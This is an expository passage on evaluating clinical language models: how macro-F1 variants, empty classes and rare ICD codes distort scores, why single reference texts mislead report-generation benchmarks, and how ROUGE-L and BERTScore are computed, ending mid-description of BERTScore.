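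## Macro-F1 and what it hides

An F1 score measures performance on one class, so a task with several classes needs an average. The choice of average can change the score far more than switching to a better model would.

### Three averages

For each class, one counts the true positives (TP, items the model correctly put in the class), the false positives (FP, items it put there wrongly) and the false negatives (FN, items it should have put there but didn't). F1 can then be written as:

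F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The three common averages are:

Macro-F1 = sum of the classes' F1 scores / number of classes

Weighted F1 = sum of (each class's F1 × its share of the items)

Micro-F1 = 2 × total TP / (2 × total TP + total FP + total FN)

If every item has exactly one label and the score includes all classes, micro-F1 equals accuracy, because each mistake adds one false positive for the predicted class and one false negative for the correct class.

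Suppose two models sort the same 1,000 notes by drug allergy. Of these notes, 900 record no allergy, 90 a mild reaction and 10 a severe one. The first model labels all ten severe reactions "no allergy" and gets everything else right. The second makes the same mistake on only five of the ten.

| Metric | No severe reactions found | Five of ten found |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (and micro-F1) | 0.990 | 0.995 |
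| Weighted F1 | 0.985 | 0.994 |
| F1 for severe reactions | 0 | 0.67 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

The first model is useless for finding dangerous allergies, and only macro-F1 and the score for that class make this obvious. Weighted F1 behaves much like accuracy. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy, partly because correcting a mistake can sometimes lower weighted F1.

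Classifying those five notes correctly raises accuracy by half a point but macro-F1 by 22 points. If the second model made five more mistakes in the largest class, labeling allergy-free notes as mild reactions, its macro-F1 would fall by only about one point.

This makes macro-F1 much less precise than you would expect from the size of the test set. A model that has an even chance of recognising each severe reaction, and makes no other kind of mistake, would find between two and eight of the ten on about 98% of test sets like this one. Its macro-F1 would then fall between 0.78 and 0.96, while the margin of error on its accuracy would be less than half a point. A five-point gap between two models' macro-F1 scores therefore means little if one class has ten test items.

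Researchers often estimate the margin by bootstrapping, in which they draw thousands of new test sets at random from the original items and recalculate the score each time. This works poorly when a model gets none of a rare class right, because it will get none right in any redrawn set either. The first model's score would look precise, even though a model that recognises a quarter of severe reactions would miss all ten about 6% of the time. Fixing this requires collecting more notes with severe reactions.

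### Different formulas with the same name

Two papers can report very different macro-F1 scores for the same predictions. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use. One averages the classes' F1 scores, as above. The other averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then calculates F1 from the two averages.

Suppose there are 100 notes of class X and 10 of class Y. A model labels 10 of the X notes correctly and labels the other 90 as Y. It labels all 10 Y notes correctly.

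| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class X | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Class Y | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

The mean of the F1 scores is 0.18, while the F1 of mean precision and mean recall is 0.55. The model labelled only 20 of 110 notes correctly, so 0.55 greatly overstates its performance. The second formula lets high precision on one class offset low recall on another, even though the model does badly on both.

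Opitz and Burst proved that calculating F1 from mean precision and mean recall never gives a lower score than averaging the F1 scores of each class, and that the two agree only when precision equals recall in every class. The gap can approach 0.5 but is usually much smaller. In simulations with moderately uneven classes, it reached about two points, enough to change the order of two close models. Opitz and Burst recommend the mean of the F1 scores, which is also the definition used here.

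Both formulas appear in research on diagnosis coding. *Effective Medical Code Prediction via Label Internal Alignment* (2023) averages the F1 scores of the codes, while *Can GPT-3.5 Generate and Code Discharge Summaries?* (2024) calculates F1 from averaged precision and recall. *ReLMem* (2026), on predictions from patients' health records, uses "Macro-F1" for an average over patient cases instead of classes. That average gives no special weight to rare diagnoses, although most readers expect macro-F1 to do so. *Entity Anchored ICD Coding* (2022) avoids the confusion by calling the average over documents "Doc" and the average over codes "Code". Hou and colleagues report a "macro-average" of 0.502 for GPT-5, meaning its average over ten datasets.

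A formula in the paper would show which version of macro-F1 was used. Opitz checked 42 papers describing recent language-processing competitions and found a formula for the metric in only 23.8% of them. In one competition, a team developed its system using one version of macro-F1 and learned later that the organisers had used the other.

### Classes with no cases

Macro-F1 also depends on which classes go into the average. If a class has no test items and the model never predicts it, its F1 is 0/0. Some researchers count this as zero and others leave the class out. Adding an empty fourth class to the allergy example and scoring it as zero would lower the second model's score from 0.89 to 0.67 and a perfect model's score from 1 to 0.75.

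Prompted models can create such a class by accident. By default, the widely used Python library scikit-learn averages over every label that appears in either the answer key or the predictions. If the second model answers "unsure" on one of the 900 allergy-free notes, "unsure" becomes a fourth class with an F1 of zero, and macro-F1 again falls to 0.67. Specifying the list of classes in advance prevents this.

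The problem distorted years of results in automatic diagnosis coding. After a hospital stay, coders assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) for billing and statistics. Researchers train models to predict these codes from discharge summaries, usually with MIMIC-III, which contains almost 9,000 different codes. Many occur only a few times, so when researchers split the notes into training and test sets, a large share of the codes don't appear in the test set.

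*Medical code prediction with multi-view convolution and description-regularized label-dependent attention* (2018) didn't report macro-F1 for the full set of codes because 54% of them had no true cases, which left their recall undefined. Other papers did report it, but *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* (2023), a replication study by Edin and colleagues, found that previous work had miscalculated macro-F1 and that correcting it doubled the score.

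An error of that size can arise when 54% of the codes count as zero whatever the model does, because even a perfect system then scores only 0.46. Leaving those codes out multiplies every score by 1/0.46, or about 2.2, so the ranking of systems tested on the same codes doesn't change. But an uncorrected macro-F1 of 0.10 and a corrected one of 0.20 could describe equally good systems.

Edin and colleagues also re-split the data to spread the codes more evenly between training and test sets. In *Graph-Constrained Policy Learning for Extreme Clinical Code Prediction*, Singh, Torres and colleagues (2026) use another solution, averaging only over codes that occur in the test set. They test on 1,000 notes with about 13 codes each, so at most about 13,000 of their 15,761 codes could appear, and the real number must be much lower because common codes recur. With this method, however, a model can wrongly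 assign any of the missing codes without lowering its macro-F1. Micro-F1 counts those mistakes, which is a good reason to report both.

### Rare codes and common codes

Even when researchers calculate it correctly, macro-F1 for diagnosis coding mostly measures performance on rare codes. *ACE-ICD* (2025) reports these results for one method on MIMIC-III:

| Codes included | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
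| The 50 most common | 75.0 | 71.6 |
| All | 62.7 | 13.2 |

Some of the drop in macro-F1 could come from codes with no test cases, but even doubling the score of 13.2 would leave it below 30. Lack of training data is the more likely cause. *Code Like Humans* (2025) cites Edin and colleagues' finding that F1 for a code rises with the number of training examples up to about 100, then levels off. Recent language models have the same difficulty. In *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026), a fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B reached a micro-F1 of 56.6 but a macro-F1 of only 11.7 on MIMIC-III.

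A system with a low macro-F1 score can still get many codes right, because macro-F1 gives rare and common codes equal weight. Gan, Rybinski and colleagues (2025) report in *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* that the 50 most common codes make up 34% of all the codes assigned in MIMIC-III. In a macro-F1 averaged over 8,929 codes, those 50 have a combined weight of about 0.6%. If a system stopped recognising all of them, including high blood pressure and heart failure, its macro-F1 would fall by less than a point.

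Testing only the 50 most common codes isn't a good solution either. Gan and colleagues found that every hospital stay in MIMIC-III had at least one code outside the top 50. Limiting the test to those codes can also change which system scores highest. In the study that introduced CAML, an early neural network for coding, a simpler network beat CAML on the top 50 but did worse on the full set.

### One dataset, two metrics

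The best-known biomedical suites use different versions of F1. In BLURB, Gu and colleagues use micro-F1 to score ChemProt, DDI2013 (drug interactions) and HoC (abstracts labelled with up to ten hallmarks of cancer, such as resistance to cell death). Chen and colleagues score all three by macro-F1, and Hou and colleagues follow them. So a higher score in BLURB than in Chen and colleagues' study isn't evidence of a better model.

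Macro-F1 and micro-F1 differ most when a model does badly on a rare class. If one of five relations accounts for 2% of the true pairs, its score has a fifth of the weight in macro-F1 but barely affects micro-F1. Rare labels are a particular concern in HoC. The version that Hou and colleagues use has only 315 test abstracts for its ten labels, so a few abstracts could decide which of two models ranks higher.

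In relation extraction, researchers must also choose whether to count "false", the label for unrelated pairs, as a class. Suppose 800 of 1,000 chemical–protein pairs are unrelated. A model that always answers "false" has a micro-F1 of 0.80 if "false" counts and zero if it doesn't. Researchers usually leave it out of micro-F1, since the aim is to find relations. To compare two published scores, a reader needs to know which classes were counted as well as the type of average.

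### Errors that cost different amounts

None of these averages weights errors by the harm they do. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that checks other models' medical answers for harmful advice and other risks. Its developers compare models by their average F1 over 11 test sets, and their largest version scores 87.4%. They also label an answer unsafe when there is too little information to call it safe, which suggests they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm.

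Consider two invented checkers, each tested on a set that includes 100 unsafe answers:

| | Unsafe answers missed | False alarms | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 20 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Checker B | 4 | 20 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

Checker A lets through five times as many unsafe answers as checker B, but the two have the same F1. F2, a variant of F1, weights a missed unsafe answer four times as heavily as a false alarm and gives checker B a clearly higher score. If a missed unsafe answer is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, F2 still understates the difference, so it is better to estimate the harm from each error and add it up directly.

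In diagnosis coding, which error is worse may depend on how the system is used. *Deep Label-Wise Attentive Temporal Convolutional Networks Improve Medical Coding* (2026) argues that recall matters more, because searching a patient's documents for a missing code takes longer than deleting a wrong suggestion. That is reasonable if a human coder reviews the suggestions. If the system submits codes automatically, a false code can be more serious, because authorities may treat some coding errors as fraud, as Gan and colleagues point out.

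F1 also gives no credit for a near miss, so a code for the wrong type of diabetes counts the same as a code for a broken leg. Singh and colleagues therefore report a second score that gives partial credit for a code in the right branch of the ICD hierarchy, and *CoPHE* (Falis, Dong and colleagues, 2021) proposes another metric based on that hierarchy. Near misses explain only a small part of the errors, though. Gan and colleagues measured the overlap between the reference codes and those predicted by PLM-ICD, a leading coding model, by dividing the number of shared codes by the number in either set. The overlap was 44% for full codes and 53% when only the first three digits had to match.

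Some of the remaining errors come from the reference labels. Singh and colleagues give the example of a patient whose record includes a code for high cholesterol or other blood fats, but whose discharge note never mentions the condition. Their model loses recall for not assigning the code, which it could only have guessed.

### True negatives and confidence

F1 doesn't count true negatives, the items a model correctly leaves out of a class. Suppose a model finds eight of ten notes that record suicidal behaviour and raises four false alarms. Its F1 for that class is 0.73 whether there are 20 other notes or 2,000, although it wrongly flags a fifth of them in the first case and only one in 500 in the second. Macro-F1 over both "yes" and "no" reflects some of this difference, because correct "no" answers count as true positives for the "no" class. In diagnosis coding, researchers usually average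 only over the codes assigned, so correct omissions don't count.

F1 also changes with how common a condition is, even if the model's error rates stay the same. Suppose a model detects 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of other patients. With 100 true cases and 100 other patients, its F1 for the condition is 0.86. With 100 true cases and 1,900 other patients, it is 0.58, because the model wrongly flags 95 patients instead of 5. Benchmark designers often include extra cases of rare conditions to make a test set useful, so a hospital can expect a lower F1 on its ordinary patients.

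Macro-F1 also doesn't measure a model's confidence. Many coding models assign each code a probability, and researchers count the code as predicted if the probability is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, F1 treats a probability of 0.51 the same as 0.99. Gan and colleagues found that many studies used 0.5 without explaining why, while Edin and colleagues chose the single threshold that gave the best micro-F1 on separate data. The threshold alone can change a ranking. With a separate threshold for each code, ACE-ICD's macro-F1 on all codes rose from 13.2 to 14.3, from just below the previous best result to just above it.

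Some metrics avoid thresholds by testing whether the model gives higher probabilities to the right codes. The most common is AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one. It can be misleading for rare codes, because so many of the negative cases are easy to rule out. PLM-ICD scores above 95% on AUC-ROC, but its mean average precision, which reflects how many of the highest-ranked predictions are right, is below 70%. Gan and colleagues recommend reporting a precision-based measure alongside AUC-ROC. Neither measure shows whether the probabilities are accurate, so a hospital that wants to send uncertain cases to a human coder also needs to check how often predictions made with 90% confidence are right.

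### When to use macro-F1

Macro-F1 is a good choice when a task has a few classes that matter about equally and enough test cases for each. It exposes a model that ignores a rare class, and it penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Opitz also notes that random guessing can't average more than 1 divided by the number of classes, which gives readers a baseline.

The main alternative is macro recall, the average of the recall for each class. Opitz favours it in some respects because it doesn't change with how common the classes are, and because it is easy to interpret as the chance that the model is right about a random item from a randomly chosen class. But it can stay high even when a model raises many false alarms. If a model finds all ten severe reactions in the allergy example but also labels 20 allergy-free notes as severe, two thirds of its "severe" labels are wrong. Its macro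 recall is still 0.99, compared with a macro-F1 of 0.83.

Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which people often recommend for uneven classes, wouldn't have helped much here. Both adjust accuracy for agreement by chance, but the model that finds no severe reactions still scores about 0.94 on each, and the one that finds half scores about 0.97.

The choice of metric can decide which system wins. In a 2017 competition to classify the sentiment of tweets, two of 37 systems tied for first place on macro recall. The system in fifth place had higher accuracy than either, and its recall ranged from 64% to 70% across the three classes, compared with 51% to 88% for one of the winners. Someone who needed reliable results on every class could reasonably have preferred the fifth system.

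A benchmark with only a few classes can report the precision, recall and number of test cases for each. A reader of the allergy results would see that the first model found none of ten severe reactions, which is more useful than an average. With thousands of ICD codes, researchers can group the codes by how often they occur and report a score for each group.

A coding department may also want to know how often a system codes an entire hospital stay without a mistake. Gan and colleagues report that human coders did this in 54% of cases in a small British study, while none of the six models that Edin and colleagues tested did it in more than 1.1%. The comparison is rough because the hospitals and coding systems differ, but a gap that large means someone would still have to check almost every stay.

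## Report generation and the trouble with reference texts

Every version of F1 depends on counting right and wrong answers, which is harder when a model writes a page of prose. Most benchmarks instead compare the model's text with a single reference, usually one that a clinician wrote for the patient's record. A low score may mean that the model wrote a bad summary or that the clinician had information the model lacked.

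### Four writing tasks

| Task | Example dataset | Input | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a scan report | MIMIC-RRS | The radiologist's findings | The impression from the same report |
| Describe an image | MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | The radiologist's report |
| Write up a visit | ACI-Bench | A conversation between doctor and patient | A visit note |
| Summarise a hospital stay | MIMIC-III | Notes from the stay | The physician's discharge summary |

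In each task, the model has to produce the same kind of text as the reference. MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports, is for models that can read images. *Lingshu* (Xu, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats radiology reports as one of three core tests for such models, alongside questions about images and about text. The radiologist who wrote the reference may have seen more than the model does. If the report says the fluid around a lung has increased since Tuesday, a model that receives only today's X-ray would have to guess.

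ACI-Bench contains 207 simulated visits to the doctor. Medical experts wrote some of the conversations, and a doctor and a volunteer acted out the others from a list of symptoms. According to Yim, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *ACI-BENCH*, an automatic system drafted the reference notes and experts then checked and rewrote them, so the references are partly machine-written. MedHELM includes this dataset, and *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* wrongly describes the conversations as real-world.

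Yim and colleagues also deleted many statements that had no basis in the conversation, such as a blood pressure reading. In a sample of 20 visits, annotators could trace 95% of the sentences in the finished notes to the conversation, compared with 84% in notes from 163 real family-medicine visits.

In MedHELM's DischargeMe and MIMIC-BHC tasks, the model receives text from the discharge summary itself and writes one section, such as the account of the hospital stay. A physician has already picked out most of what matters in that text. Writing the whole summary from the earlier notes is much harder, partly because there can be so many notes (one stay in MIMIC-III has 1,233).

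### Why another clinician would write something different

A hospital needs only one discharge summary for each stay, so benchmark designers usually have only one reference text. Producing more takes clinicians a lot of time. For *Consultation Checklists* (Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues, 2022), clinicians took about an hour to list everything said in a ten-minute consultation.

Even these lists differed when two clinicians each listed every fact in the same ten consultations. About 94% of the first clinician's items also appeared in the second's list, but only 78% of the second's appeared in the first's. An ordinary note leaves more room for disagreement, because its author also decides what to leave out and where to put the rest. Visit notes have no universal format, so one doctor may give past illnesses their own section while another includes them in the history of the current problem.

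In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, Moramarco and colleagues (2022) had five general practitioners listen to 57 acted consultations and correct five notes for each. The practitioners did not know that the consulting doctor had written one of the notes. On average, they found 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions in the doctor's note, compared with 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions in the models' notes.

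Some of the doctor's errors were real. One note said that the patient's wife and children had also been vomiting, when only one child had vomited and the wife was well. A model that reported this correctly would lose points when scored against that note. In another note, reviewers marked statements as incorrect where the doctor had inferred conditions that the patient never named, but a senior clinician found nothing wrong with them. Many of the omissions were a matter of style, since some reviewers wanted a thorough note and others wanted only the most important facts.

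When Savkov and colleagues replaced the doctor's note with a fuller reference, a checklist of everything said in the consultation, ROUGE-L's rank correlation with clinicians' judgements rose from 0.431 to 0.636. The test covered only 20 consultations, but it suggests that poor scores are partly due to the reference.

### FairSumEval

In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) developed FairSumEval to measure how much of a physician's discharge summary a model could have found in the notes. A language model, GPT-OSS 120B, splits the physician's summary and the generated one into single facts. It then checks whether the notes given to the summarising model fully support each fact, and whether the other summary contains it.

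There are six possible results, as in this invented example:

| Fact | In the notes? | In the physician's summary? | In the model's summary? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient had pneumonia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Supported match |
| An X-ray showed fluid around the left lung | Yes | Yes | No | Supported omission |
| Nurses stopped the oxygen on day three | Yes | No | Yes | Supported addition |
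| The patient should finish the antibiotics at home | No | Yes | Yes | Unsupported match |
| The patient should see a lung specialist in two weeks | No | Yes | No | Unsupported omission |
| The patient should not drive | No | No | Yes | Unsupported addition |

ROUGE-L can't distinguish between the two omissions, although only the missing X-ray result is a failure to summarise the notes.

Dua and colleagues calculate one overlap score for supported facts and another for unsupported facts, using the same formula:

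Overlap = M / (R + G − M)

R is the number of facts in the physician's summary, and G is the number in the generated one. M is the average of the number of physician's facts that appear in the generated summary and the number of generated facts that appear in the physician's summary. These two numbers can differ because one summary may state as two facts what the other states as one. A score of 1 means complete agreement.

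For Llama 3.3 70B, the totals for supported facts across all patients are R = 6,301 and G = 6,814. The two match counts are 2,091 and 3,240, so M is about 2,666 and the overlap is 0.255. Dua and colleagues get the same figure by calculating the score for each patient and then averaging.

They tested Llama and Med42, a medical model of the same size, on 200 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III:

| | Physicians | Llama 3.3 70B | Med42 70B |
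|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the summaries | 33,522 | 10,417 | 11,900 |
| Share supported by the notes | 18.8% | 65.4% | 63.5% |
| Overlap with physicians, supported facts | – | 0.255 | 0.236 |
| Overlap with physicians, unsupported facts | – | 0.030 | 0.026 |
| ROUGE-L's correlation with supported overlap | – | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| ROUGE-L's correlation with unsupported overlap | – | 0.49 | 0.42 |

Fewer than one in five of the physicians' facts had support in the notes. A summariser that reported every supported fact and nothing else would have a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.188, for an F1 of 0.32. A reader who saw only that score would think the model was poor.

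The references only partly explain why Llama's summaries missed so many of the physicians' facts. The summaries contained about 8% of all those facts, and still only 33% of the ones Llama could have found in the notes. Some of the missing facts may have been unimportant, since Llama also included 3,574 supported facts that the physicians left out, but it probably missed a good deal of useful information.

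ROUGE-L was a poor guide to how well Llama had used the notes. Its scores were higher when Llama agreed with the physician about facts that weren't in the notes, but had almost no relationship with agreement about facts that were. This is plausible because unsupported facts make up 81% of the physicians' summaries, so most of the wording a model could match describes those facts. BERTScore showed the same pattern for Llama, but for Med42 it wasn't clearly more related to either kind of agreement.

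Length may explain part of the correlation. The physicians' summaries averaged 168 facts and Llama's averaged 52. When a physician writes an especially long summary, both ROUGE-L and the unsupported overlap will tend to fall, even if the model's text is no worse. Comparing patients whose references are about the same length would help show how much of the correlation is due to length.

The supported overlap isn't a complete measure of quality either. Med42 included 43% of the supported facts in the physicians' summaries, compared with 33% for Llama, but its overlap score was lower because it also added more supported facts that the physicians had left out. A doctor might prefer Med42 for a draft they plan to shorten and Llama for a brief summary.

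When another language model compared the two summaries for each patient, its choice depended on the criterion. It chose Med42 as having fewer supported omissions for 98 patients and Llama for 48. It chose Llama as having fewer supported additions for 159 patients and Med42 for 21. On overall quality, it chose Med42 for 86 patients and Llama for 77, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

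### Unsupported does not mean wrong

Dua and colleagues warn that an unsupported fact may well be correct. A physician may have only just decided to change a drug, or may have learned something by talking to the patient. The models also received only written notes, without the laboratory results or medication orders that hospitals store in separate tables. If a physician lists 20 correct blood test results and no note mentions them, all 20 count as unsupported.

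The 18.8% figure therefore reflects what was in this set of notes, and a hospital that gave a model the full record would probably find more support. Missing notes may also matter, because MIMIC-III has notes only from intensive care, as Landes, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstract Meaning Representation for Hospital Discharge Summarization*. The physician who writes the discharge summary may also know what happened on an ordinary ward.

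The limit on how much the models could read doesn't seem to explain the low support alone. They had room for only about 5,650 tokens, so for 86 of the 200 patients the team kept the earliest notes and cut the later ones. Support was even lower, at 14.3%, among the other 114 patients, whose notes fitted completely. These patients probably had shorter records, which left fewer places to find support.

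Errors by the grading model matter more. Five clinicians agreed with it on 19 of 20 decisions about support, but that is a small sample. Claude Opus 4.6 checked 797 decisions without seeing the original labels, and agreed with 90% of the "supported" labels and 86% of the "unsupported" ones. If Claude was right whenever the two models disagreed, and the same error rates apply to the physicians' facts, the notes supported about 28% of those facts instead of 18.8%. The same correction lowers Llama's share only from 65% to 64%, so the gap between physicians and models remains large.

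The main result also held with other summarising models. In a repeat with Gemma 3 27B and MedGemma 27B, 18.3% of the physicians' facts had support, compared with 58.6% and 67.9% of the models' facts.

The models' own unsupported facts are harder to judge. Llama produced 3,603 of them, and about a quarter also appeared in the physician's summary and are probably true. The rest could include inventions, reasonable inferences and facts that the grading model missed in the notes. A clinician would have to check them against the full record.

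### Notes and summaries in different words

Landes and colleagues joined all of a patient's earlier hospital notes from MIMIC-III into one text and scored it against the discharge summary that the physician had written. No model wrote any of the text, yet ROUGE-L was only 12.4% and BLEU, another measure of shared wording, was 6.4%. They concluded that these metrics are of little help for discharge summaries.

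*Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation* (Landes, Rao and colleagues, 2026) attributes the low scores to differences in wording. That is probably part of the explanation, but the notes are also much longer than the summaries. Suppose the notes are four times as long as the summary and contain all its words in the same order. Recall would be 1 and precision 0.25, so a ROUGE-L score that combines the two would be 0.40. A good summariser would leave out most of the notes, so the 12.4% is not an upper limit on its score.

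Keeping the original wording doesn't guarantee a useful summary. One system copies sentences from the notes and sorts them into sections. Two reviewers gave its 133 MIMIC-III summaries an average of 5 out of 5 for correctness, but 1 out of 5 for completeness.

### Faulty references in MedHELM

Bedi, Cui and colleagues checked the references in five MedHELM benchmarks that they had built from existing medical data. In three of the benchmarks, a language model flagged fewer than 5% of the references as problematic, but it flagged more in MIMIC-RRS and MTSamples Procedures. Some MIMIC-RRS impressions included information from the patient's record that wasn't in the findings given to the models being tested.

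The sample item from MTSamples Procedures has a different problem. The task is to write "a reasonable treatment plan", but the reference describes a shoulder operation, including the anaesthetic and the patient's position. A model could write a sensible plan that has almost nothing in common with the reference.

The faulty references did not change MedHELM's ranking of models. Its jury of language models gave similar average scores whether or not the reference was flagged, and Bedi, Cui and colleagues explain that the jury uses the reference only when necessary. This is more reassuring about the ranking than about the grades, because a jury that ignored every reference would also give similar scores, even if it missed errors that a good reference would have exposed. ROUGE-L and BERTScore are more vulnerable because they always compare the output with the reference, even when the reference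 is bad.

### A high score for the wrong patient's note

Yim and colleagues included a deliberately crude baseline in their tests on ACI-Bench. For each new conversation, a program found the most similar of 67 training conversations and returned the note from that visit unchanged, even though it was about a different patient.

These results are averages over 40 visits for the part of the note that covers the patient's complaint and history. The last column is an F1 score for the medical concepts that the two texts share.

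| Source of the note | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Medical concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another patient's note | 31.6 | 72.1 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4 | 26.6 | 63.3 | 44.3 |
| BART, fine-tuned on ACI-Bench | 35.8 | 72.4 | 47.8 |

The wrong patient's history scored higher on both ROUGE-L and BERTScore than GPT-4's summary of the right conversation. That history had the expected headings and stock phrases, but its medical content overlapped with the reference only about half as much as GPT-4's did. On the full note, GPT-4 scored higher on ROUGE-L, though only by 46.0 to 40.5.

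The fine-tuned BART model beat GPT-4 on ROUGE-L for the full note, 48.6 to 46.0, but GPT-4 scored higher on medical concepts, 57.8 to 48.2. Yim and colleagues attribute BART's ROUGE-L advantage to its use of the section headings and standard examination phrases it learned from the dataset.

GPT-4 had little chance to learn that style, because its prompt named four sections and included no sample note. MedHELM uses almost the same prompt, and its sample reference begins with "Chief complaint", a heading the prompt doesn't request. Adding a few example notes to the prompt would make the comparison fairer, but a higher score might then reflect better formatting rather than better medical content. Benchmark designers could also score another patient's note and report the result alongside the models' scores, to show how much of a score comes from style alone.

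## ROUGE-L and BERTScore on clinical text

ROUGE-L and BERTScore measure how closely a text resembles a reference, but they don't check whether the two agree on the facts. This is why another patient's note could outscore GPT-4 on ACI-Bench. ROUGE-L can be calculated by hand, so it is easy to see how a report can reverse a finding and still score well. BERTScore needs a language model and handles synonyms better, but it has some of the same faults.

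### How ROUGE-L works

Lin (2004) designed the ROUGE family of metrics to evaluate summaries. ROUGE-L is based on the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between.

Suppose the reference has m words and the generated text has n. L(i, j) is the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i words of the reference and the first j words of the generated text:

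L(i, j) = 0, if i or j is 0

L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1, if word i of the reference is the same as word j of the generated text

L(i, j) = the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1), otherwise

A program fills in a grid of these values, starting with the shortest stretches of text. The last value, L(m, n), covers both texts in full, and the scores follow from it:

Recall = L(m, n) / m

Precision = L(m, n) / n

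F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × L(m, n) / (m + n)

Take the reference "small left pleural effusion no pneumothorax", which describes a little fluid around the left lung and no leaked air. A model reports the same two findings in the other order. In this grid, the rows are the reference and the columns are the model's text:

| | no | pneumothorax | small | left | pleural | effusion |
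|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| pleural | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| effusion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| no | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| pneumothorax | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The bottom right value is 4, the length of the longest shared sequence, "small left pleural effusion", so F is 8/12, or 0.67. The sequence can't also include "no pneumothorax", because those words come last in one text and first in the other, so the model loses a third of its score for a correct report.

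Two other reports show how far the score can be from a clinician's view:

| Generated text | Words in sequence | Precision | Recall | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Small left pleural effusion and pneumothorax" | 5 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 0.83 |
| "No pneumothorax small left pleural effusion" | 4 | 4/6 | 4/6 | 0.67 |
| "Minor left sided pleural fluid lung fully expanded" | 2 | 2/8 | 2/6 | 0.29 |

The first report scores highest, although it wrongly lists a pneumothorax, which can need urgent treatment. The last report means nearly the same as the reference but shares only the words "left" and "pleural" with it.

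Word order carries meaning in some sentences. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". ROUGE-L gives "police kill the gunman" a higher score than "the gunman kill police", because the first shares three words with the reference in the same order and the second only two. The order of findings in a radiology report usually doesn't matter, because they are more like items on a list.

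### Recall, length and long reports

Some researchers report ROUGE-L as recall, while others report it as an F-score. The difference is large when a model writes too much, because recall does not penalize extra words. If a 60-word report contains the six-word reference in full, its recall is 1.00 but its F-score is 0.18.

F has the opposite problem when the two texts should differ in length. If the shorter text has m words and the longer one has n, F can't exceed 2m / (m + n), even if every word of the shorter text matches. In the study by Dua and colleagues, the physicians' discharge summaries had more than three times as many facts as Llama's. If the word counts were in the same proportion, Llama's F could be at most about 0.47.

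A single wrong word also lowers ROUGE-L less in a longer text. In the six-word example, changing "no" to "and" lowers the score by 17 points. In a 200-word note, one wrong word lowers a perfect score by only half a point, whether the word is "the" or the dose of a blood thinner.

### Line breaks, word endings and software

Two researchers can calculate different ROUGE-L scores for the same pair of texts if they use different versions of the metric. Google's Python package *rouge-score 0.1.2* (2022) offers a sentence-level version and a summary-level version. The sentence-level version ignores line breaks and treats each text as one sequence, as in the examples above. The summary-level version treats each line as a sentence, compares every line of the reference with every line of the generated text, and pools the words that match.

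Suppose the reference puts "small left pleural effusion" on one line and "no pneumothorax" on the next. A slash marks the line break in the generated texts:

| Generated text | Sentence-level F | Summary-level F |
|---|---|---|
| "No pneumothorax / small left pleural effusion" | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| "Small left pleural effusion / and pneumothorax" | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| "No left pleural effusion / small pneumothorax" | 0.67 | 1.00 |

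The summary-level version no longer penalises the model for reordering the findings. But the last report also earns a perfect score, even though it gets both findings wrong. Its "small" comes from the line about the pneumothorax and its "no" from the line about the effusion, but the score doesn't reflect this swap because the metric pools matches across lines.

The result also depends on whether the saved file has line breaks. Without them, the summary-level version compares the text as a single line and gives the sentence-level score, unless the researcher sets the package to split the text into sentences.

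Optional stemming removes common word endings before the comparison. Without it, "effusions" doesn't match "effusion", and a report with that one extra letter scores 0.83, the same as the report with the invented pneumothorax. With stemming, it scores 1.00. The package's stemmer follows rules for regular English endings, so it doesn't match "metastasis" with its plural, "metastases".

The package also converts the text to lower case and replaces everything except unaccented letters and digits with spaces. "HIV+" and "HIV-" both become "hiv", so a wrong test result written that way doesn't lower the score. The package removes Chinese and Arabic text unless the researcher supplies another way of splitting it into words.

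ROUGE scores also vary with the software. The original program could remove about 600 common words before scoring, including numbers and the names of days and months, but Google's version omits this option. Most such lists also contain "no" and "and", and removing both would raise the score of the invented pneumothorax from 0.83 to 1.00. Google also warns that some other Python versions give different results from the original program. A gap of a few points between two papers may therefore come from the software, unless both used the same package and options.

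### How BERTScore works

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to give credit for paraphrases. In one of their examples, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR, two older metrics, score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" because it shares more words with the reference. BERTScore can give partial credit for "imported" because it is close in meaning to "foreign".

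The calculation has five steps:

1. Split both texts into tokens (word pieces).
2. Run each text through an encoder, a language model such as BERT that turns every token into a vector, or list of numbers. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "cold" has one vector in "cold hands" and another in "caught a cold".
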